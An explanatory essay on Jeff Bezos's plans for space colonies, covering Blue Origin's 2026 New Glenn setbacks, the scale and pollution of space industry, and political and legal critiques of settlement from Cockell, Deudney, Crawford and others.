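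On 28 May 2026 the next New Glenn exploded during an engine test. The blast destroyed the rocket and damaged the company's only working launch pad, according to Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026). Bezos said in Paris that the company had been lucky, because the fuel tanks survived and debris missed another booster nearby. Workers cleared the wreckage in nine days. To save time, Blue Origin decided to lift future rockets onto the pad with a crane instead of rebuilding the machine that raised earlier ones.

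In August Blue Origin said it had found the cause of the New Glenn explosion and would have a fix ready by the end of the month, according to Phelan's *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad* (2026). Bezos had promised a flight before the end of 2026, but in November the target slipped to January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

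The explosion also pushed the flight of Blue Origin's first cargo lander, Blue Moon Mark 1, from late summer 2026 to early 2027. The lander can carry three tonnes to the Moon's surface. NASA is counting on the same type of lander to deliver a rover that will look for ice, and has a $3.4 billion contract with Blue Origin for a larger version to carry astronauts. In Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026), a NASA manager says the agency is considering launching the undamaged Mark 1 on another company's rocket.

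The most direct progress towards industry in space is a solar cell that Blue Origin made from simulated regolith, a copy of the loose dust and rock on the Moon's surface. Bezos held up the cell during the CNBC interview. To make such cells, the company melts the simulated regolith and passes an electric current through it, which separates out oxygen, iron, aluminium and silicon, and then purifies the silicon. This shows that the chemistry works on Earth. A lunar factory would have to run the process with real regolith, in a vacuum, through two-week nights, and with nobody nearby to make repairs.

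Blue Origin wants to launch 100 times a year, far more often than its recent three flights in fifteen months. It may already build engines fast enough. According to the transcript *Jeff Bezos speaks at the VivaTech conference in Paris* (2026), the company finishes one of its main engines every four days. Each New Glenn booster has seven, so this rate is enough for 13 new boosters a year, and each would have to fly about eight times to reach 100 launches. The upper stages are harder because Blue Origin discards them after each flight and would need to build 100 a year.

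Bezos has funded Blue Origin mainly by selling Amazon shares. Blue Origin now employs 14,000 people, and he told CNBC that he was considering outside investors for the first time. They would probably care more about satellites, data centres and defence contracts than about colonies that people might live in two generations from now.

### The scale of heavy industry

Even at its target of 100 New Glenn flights a year, Blue Origin would carry 4,500 tonnes into orbit annually, about as much as the world's steelworks produce in 75 seconds. The company is developing a larger New Glenn that can carry 70 tonnes. At the same flight rate, it would carry 7,000 tonnes a year, equal to just under two minutes of steel production.

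A lunar steel industry would use ore from the Moon, so rockets would only have to bring the machinery. If each tonne of machinery could make 100 tonnes of steel a year, replacing the world's output would take about 19 million tonnes of machinery, which the larger rocket would need roughly 2,700 years to launch. The only way around this is O'Neill's idea of having factories in space make most of the parts for more factories, but nobody has built the first such factory.

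Weight is no obstacle for chips, because all the silicon wafers that the world's chipmakers buy in a year weigh roughly 14,000 tonnes, which the larger New Glenn could carry in 200 flights. But chip-making causes much less pollution than steelmaking, and moving only the industries that are easiest to move would leave most of the damage on Earth. Steelmakers can cut their emissions without leaving Earth by using hydrogen instead of coal, although this costs more.

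Frequent launches would also pollute the upper atmosphere. In *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025), Laura Revell and colleagues modelled about 2,000 launches a year, roughly six times the present number. They found that the launches would thin the ozone layer by about 0.3 per cent on average, and by up to 4 per cent over Antarctica in spring. Most of the harm came from soot and the chlorine in solid fuel. New Glenn uses no solid fuel, and its upper stage burns hydrogen, which makes no soot. But its booster burns methane, and scientists have few measurements of how much soot methane engines leave at high altitude. Sending up a million tonnes of machinery a year would take over 14,000 flights of the larger rocket, seven times as many launches as in the study.

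Satellites also pollute when they burn up on re-entry. Researchers who flew instruments through the stratosphere reported in 2023 that about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid droplets there contained metal from burnt-up spacecraft. If Blue Origin launched all 51,600 Sunrise satellites, replaced them every five years and let the old ones re-enter, about 28 would burn up every day. Scientists do not yet know how much harm the metal does.

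### Bezos's recent forecasts

In 2019 Bezos said that building the colonies would be a job for the children in his audience and for their children. iProfesional's *Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that in October 2025, at Italian Tech Week in Turin, he predicted that millions of people would be living in space within a couple of decades. He said they would go because they wanted to, and that robots would do most of the work because sending them is cheaper than sending people.

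About ten people live in orbit now. To reach two million by 2045, the number would have to double every 13 months for 19 years. At 1,000 tonnes per person, their homes would weigh two billion tonnes, unless they had much less shielding.

Robots also remove the main economic reason for people to live in a colony, which for O'Neill was building power satellites. If machines do that work, residents will have to bring money from Earth or find jobs they can do from anywhere, and living in a colony will be an extremely expensive choice.

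At VivaTech in June 2026, Bezos mentioned O'Neill's colonies, but cleaning up the Earth had become his main argument. He said that if space travel becomes cheap and reliable enough, and materials can come from the Moon and asteroids, "this garden planet can be returned to its pre–Industrial Revolution state". *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’* (Gioino, 2026) reports the same words and conditions as the clip of the talk.

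Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, was probably the one who said that, with polluting industry gone, Earth "could support three times the population", although the transcript of the talk attributes the remark to Bezos. The speaker calls the staff the most dedicated team he has ever worked for, which would be odd coming from the company's owner, and Bezos later says that "Dave" had already made the point about Earth.

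Whoever said it, the promise of three times today's population is hard to reconcile with a return to pre-industrial nature. That would be about 25 billion people, more than twice the peak that the United Nations projects, while fewer than a billion lived on Earth before the Industrial Revolution. The extra people would also need food, and neither man proposed moving the farms, which take up nearly half of the world's habitable land. Towns, roads and factories together cover about 1 per cent, so removing the factories would free very little space for people or wildlife.

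## Who would rule the colonies: political criticism since 2019

In his May 2019 talk, Bezos described the colonies' climate and design but left open who would own them, whose law would apply and whether residents could vote. He promised weather like Maui's on its best day, all year round, and suggested copying historic cities or setting some colonies aside as national parks. His comparison of Blue Origin with the postal service suggests that other people would found the colonies, using the cheap transport he hopes to provide. The nearest thing to a habitat that the company has announced is Orbital Reef, a small space station that it markets as a business park.

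Bezos's critics argue that some of the colonies' politics will depend on the engineering and on who pays for it. They therefore think the question of government is worth raising now, even though Bezos expects his audience's grandchildren to build the colonies.

### Air, water and the way out

In 2008 Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* that space settlements would produce some of the most appalling tyrannies people could devise. On Earth nobody owns the air, and an unhappy subject can sometimes leave or hide. In a sealed habitat machines supply the air, so everyone depends on the people who run them, and a ruler can defend almost any restriction as a safety measure. Cockell feared that laws strong enough to protect freedom in a settlement would themselves become a kind of despotism.

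Scientific American's *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies* applies this worry to private owners. It describes a hypothetical city on Mars where one company owns the buildings, water and air, and anyone who borrowed the fare is effectively an indentured servant. Most of the evidence concerns Musk's record as an employer. The essay also criticises Bezos over labour problems at Amazon and claims that freedom from government oversight is one of Orbital Reef's perks. That claim is overstated because international law makes a national government responsible for what its companies do in space, which the essay itself acknowledges for other worlds.

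The essay is more convincing on enforcement. A government's only hold over a distant settlement might be to stop the supply ships, which could kill everyone there. Bezos's colonies would be a few days from Earth, so police and inspectors could reach them, but they would still need someone to let them dock. Public ownership would not remove the danger. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance*, a journal article about future settlements, makes an argument that its author thinks applies in much the same way under government control.

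Cutting off the air, as Cockell fears a ruler might, would be a much weaker threat in a large colony such as an O'Neill cylinder than in a lunar base with a few days' reserve. NASA's 1975 design held 4.4 tonnes of air per resident, about half of it oxygen. A person uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, so if all the air plants stopped, the residents alone would take about seven years to use up the supply. Their carbon dioxide would become dangerous sooner, but only after months. Soil microbes could speed this up, as they did in Biosphere 2. A ruler also could not withhold air from one troublemaker, because everyone would share it. Water, electricity, food and the docking ports would be better means of control.

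Cockell does not conclude that people should stay on Earth. In *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (2009), he called for many competing institutions to prevent monopolies, above all in oxygen. He later proposed "freedom engineering", such as avoiding a single central oxygen plant, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*. Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) describes his suggestion that engineers add liberty to the lists of hazards they already work through when designing a spacecraft. Introducing a later book, Cockell (2022) accepted that some central power is inevitable, because anarchy in space would be an instant disaster.

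Extra oxygen plants would meet little political opposition, because any sensible colony would want them in case of breakdowns. But they would protect freedom only if different people controlled different plants.

O'Neill hoped that with many small, movable colonies, people could leave the bad ones. The history of company towns gives this some support. The economist Price Fishback studied American coal towns of the early twentieth century and found that company stores charged about as much as independent shops nearby. Mine owners had to compete for workers, who could move to another mine.

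Moving between neighbouring colonies could be cheap, but a place to live in the new one would be expensive. A capsule released from the rim of a full-size cylinder would fly off at 180 metres per second without an engine and reach a colony 200 km away in under 20 minutes. At NASA's figure of 1,000 tonnes per resident, a place in a new colony would cost $1 million even if the finished structure and shield cost only a dollar a kilogram. People who owned a share of their old colony could sell it, but they would get little for it if everyone wanted to leave. Tenants in company housing who still owed their fare would have nothing to sell.

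A whole colony could move too, slowly. If the residents of NASA's 10-million-tonne design used one of O'Neill's mass drivers to eject 400,000 tonnes of its shield, they would change the colony's speed by 100 metres per second in about a year and a half. Moving might free them from a foreign power, but it would not help someone whose oppressor lived in the same colony.

### Who gets to live on Earth

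After the 2019 talk, several critics compared Bezos's colonies to *Elysium*, a 2013 film in which the rich live on a luxurious wheel in orbit and everyone else stays on a ruined Earth. The comparison appeared in Futurism and in an opinion piece for NBC News. Vice complained that Bezos never mentioned the working-class people whose labour would build the colonies. Jacobin's *We Don’t Need Space Colonies, and We Definitely Don’t Need Jeff Bezos* (2019) answered his line about Mozarts and Einsteins by pointing out that millions of talented people already toil in obscurity, many of them for people like him.

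The film reverses Bezos's plan. He wants to move heavy industry off Earth, not poor people, and now expects robots to do most of the work in space. But if Earth is the best place to live, as he says, and only a few people can live there, the plan would be unfair to those who have to live in space rather than to those on Earth.

In November 2021, at a forum in Washington, Bezos said that people born in the colonies might visit Earth the way Americans visit Yellowstone National Park. Someone asked him who would get to stay on Earth. The columnist Peter Franklin (2021) noticed that Bezos gave no direct answer, though he may not have heard the question. Franklin calculated that 10 billion people on Earth out of a trillion would literally be the one per cent, and he expected them to pay for the privilege.

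Nobody would have to expel the other 99 per cent, since nearly all of them would be born in space. But even the Yellowstone visits would be hard to provide. If 990 billion people each came to Earth once in an 80-year life, some 34 million would arrive every day, and rockets would have to lift as many back into space. The arrivals alone would be about two and a half times the number of passengers the world's airlines now carry each day. Most people in Bezos's future would never visit Earth.

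Advocates of settlement usually speak of what "we" will do in space. Critics object that this hides who gains and who loses. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, defends the word as a plain reference to our species. That defense is fair when the subject is extinction, which would happen to everyone, but it does not help decide who may live in Europe and who must live in an O'Neill cylinder.

In *Jeff Bezos's new plans for space have stirred up old fights*, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces the politics of the proposal to arguments within science fiction. During his talk, Bezos played part of a television discussion between O'Neill and the novelist Isaac Asimov, who called his fellow writers' habit of imagining settlements only on planets "planetary chauvinism". O'Neill's idea soon attracted politicians too. In 1981 Newt Gingrich, then a young Republican congressman, introduced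 a bill that would have given American settlements in space constitutional protections, self-government and a route to statehood. The bill failed, but it addressed matters that Bezos has not taken up in forty years.

### War between settlements

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers space settlement a threat to human survival. He made the full case in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) and a shorter one in an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016). In his account, people spread to many separate settlements with no authority above them and become rivals, as states on Earth always have. Over generations the settlers grow apart, perhaps even into different species with the help of genetic engineering. They also control technology far more destructive than nuclear weapons. To protect itself, Earth unites under a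 single, harshly hierarchical government and surrounds itself with weapons. He thinks the colonies themselves are "more likely to be micro-totalitarian than free".

Deudney worries most about diverted asteroids being used as weapons. In *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023), he argues that the technique NASA tested on Dimorphos would work equally well for protecting Earth, mining and bombardment. He estimates that the asteroids whose orbits could cross Earth's path hold ten million to a hundred million times the destructive energy of all nuclear weapons. This estimate may be too high, but Eros alone, hitting Earth at 20 km per second, would release about 100,000 times the energy of today's nuclear arsenals.

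A civilisation that builds colonies could steer an asteroid, though not one as large as Eros. A rock 300 metres across weighs about 28 million tonnes. One of O'Neill's mass drivers, installed on the rock, could change its speed by 10 metres per second in five months by throwing pieces of it into space. Ten years later the rock would be nearly 10 million km from where it would otherwise have been. If it hit Earth, it would explode with a force of about 1,300 megatons, some 25 times that of the largest bomb ever tested.

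Deudney concedes that people on Earth would have little reason to attack one another like this, since a large impact would wreck the attacker's climate too. His plausible cases involve settlers on Mars or the asteroids. The colonies Bezos describes, by contrast, would be near Earth, depend on it at first for vital parts, and be easy targets themselves. The mass driver on the Moon would be a poor weapon because its 9 kg loads would burn up in Earth's atmosphere.

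Deudney's argument about orbit as military high ground does apply near Earth, and the danger it describes could arise long before the first colony. Any country that could shoot down everyone else's rockets from orbit would in practice rule the world. He thinks very large structures in orbit, even peaceful ones such as power satellites, would give their owners military reach over the whole planet, and that it is unrealistic to expect nobody to use it.

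The distant dangers would arise if Bezos's plan succeeded. The Moon would be an awkward source of rock for a million colonies, so miners would work the asteroids. People in space would outnumber those on Earth by 99 to one.

The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* gives the most detailed reply. A given asteroid may not pass close to a given target for centuries, and an attacker would usually have to push it years in advance, while others tracking it could see the change. Nuclear warheads are faster, more accurate and easier to hide. Miners would probably process the rock where they found it and send home only the products, so they would get little practice at aiming asteroids. Colonies in open space could also try to move out of the way.

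This is a good answer to the fear of a surprise attack. Earth would have years to respond, and pushing an asteroid off target is much easier than putting it on target. But the defence requires ships that can reach the asteroid, and settlements further out might have more of them than Earth. The reply is less convincing about tyranny. It argues that the Soviet Union and other totalitarian states faced no more outside danger than countries that stayed free, but foreign armies had intervened in Russia during the civil war that established the Soviet state.

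The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, asks whether each of the risks Deudney describes would be worse if people settled space than if they stayed on Earth. He argues that genetic modification and dangerous AI could arrive either way, and that bases across the solar system would help to intercept natural asteroids. But he admits there "really may be an issue here" with war between peoples who have grown apart. He leans towards settling space, but without much confidence.

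Whether one government could cover the solar system depends partly on how fast messages travel. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on past empires, that a government can work if messages take no more than three months to arrive. A radio signal reaches Mars in about 20 minutes. Crawford (2022) notes in *Brightening the Skies* that a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

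Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck in London, agrees with Deudney that unregulated expansion would be dangerous. He proposes a federation that would include every colony from its foundation and guarantee its residents' rights. It could start with stronger UN oversight and a world space agency. His model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming totalitarian. This record is less reassuring than he suggests. Crawford acknowledges the Civil War, but for decades the same constitution allowed states to keep millions of people enslaved, and later to stop most of their descendants from voting. A federation protects people in its colonies only if the central government is willing to act against the local one.

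Deudney would prefer humanity to give up large-scale settlement, at least until it has learned to keep the peace on Earth. Bayesian Investor, a declared opponent, objects in *Book review* (2023) that Deudney provides little support for his prediction that his policies would work out better. Keeping people out of space for centuries would also be difficult in practice, because every country with rockets would have to agree and someone would have to enforce the agreement. That would itself take something like a world government.

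In an earlier paper, *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022), Gottlieb asked who would build a settlement large enough to protect humanity. He thinks building one would take at least a century, and voters care little about benefits that far off. In one survey he cites, Americans would give up 45 lives a hundred years from now to save one today. Democracies would therefore tend to delay until a disaster was close and then build the settlement badly. A dictatorship obsessed with its own survival might start sooner, but it would bring its politics to the settlement.

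Gottlieb's paper leaves out the possibility of a private funder like Bezos. He is spending his own money on something he does not expect to live to see, and voters cannot cut his budget. That makes a patient, careful start more likely, but it also gives the public less control over how the project begins.

### Law for a million residents

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began writing *A City on Mars* (2023) as space enthusiasts but came to advise waiting before settling space. They argue that nobody knows whether people can have healthy children there, and that a scramble for territory under unclear law could cause conflict on Earth. They would rather do the research and improve the treaties first, then send a large group of settlers. *Critique of A City on Mars*, published in a National Space Society journal, responds to the book in more than 70 pages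 but gives the couple "a few claps of applause" for moving the debate forward. Their warning about territory applies most directly to the Moon, where the ice lies in a limited number of dark craters near the poles, and less to O'Neill colonies, which face no comparable shortage of empty space.

The science writer Adam Becker is more hostile. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he connects Bezos's vision to O'Neill's plans, which impressed Bezos at school. Watching *Star Trek* gave Becker similar hopes as a child, but then, he writes, "I grew up." He thinks billionaires help fringe philosophies thrive and proposes capping personal fortunes at $500 million.

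The Space Review's 2025 review of Becker's *More Everything Forever* criticizes his engineering. Becker blames the lack of colonies partly on the failure of the mass driver, but nobody has built one at full scale, so it has not failed. The reviewer also accuses him of confusing what people cannot do now with what they can never do, and compares settlement today to building an F-35 fighter in 1925. These corrections are fair, and Bezos's plan is no worse because he first liked it at school. But they do not answer Becker's complaint about money. Wendell Berry objected in the 1970s that taxpayers would have to pay for the colonies, but taxpayers could at least vote against public spending, whereas they have no vote on how a private fortune is spent.

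Governments have some power over such a project under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main spacefaring countries have joined. Article II forbids countries from claiming any part of space, the Moon or a planet as territory, whether by declaration, use or occupation. Under this rule, a free-floating colony has an advantage over a Mars city because it needs no land.

A colony would still need land for its mines. Housing a million people requires about a billion tonnes of material, or all the regolith from 125 square kilometres of the Moon to a depth of five metres. The treaty doesn't make clear whether a company owns what it digs up, though US law has allowed American companies to own it since 2015. Even so, a company that kept rivals out of an area that size for decades, with its government's support, would come very close to occupying it.

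Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. SpaceX therefore cannot make Mars a "free planet" by declaring it one in the terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet business, as it has tried to do. But each country decides how strict to be, so the owner of a colony could look for a lenient government, as shipowners do when they register vessels in Liberia or Panama.

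Under Article VIII, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its "personnel". This works for a capsule with a small crew, but it is less clear how it would apply to a colony that workers assembled in space from lunar metal, or to a child born there, who would not normally be called personnel. If the United States registered the colony, American law would probably cover all million residents, including foreigners who could not vote in American elections.

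The residents might eventually want independence, and the treaty has no procedure for that. A state normally needs territory. In 1978 a German court refused to treat Sealand, an old gun platform in the North Sea, as a state, partly because a man-made structure is not land. If other countries recognised a colony as a state, it would not have signed the treaty, so lawyers would argue over whether the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit still bound it. Countries that have signed can withdraw with a year's notice.

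The best time to deal with many of these problems is before construction, while the owner still needs a government's permission. A licence could require elections once the population reached a certain size, separate owners for the air and water plants, and a fund to pay the fare of anyone who wanted to leave.
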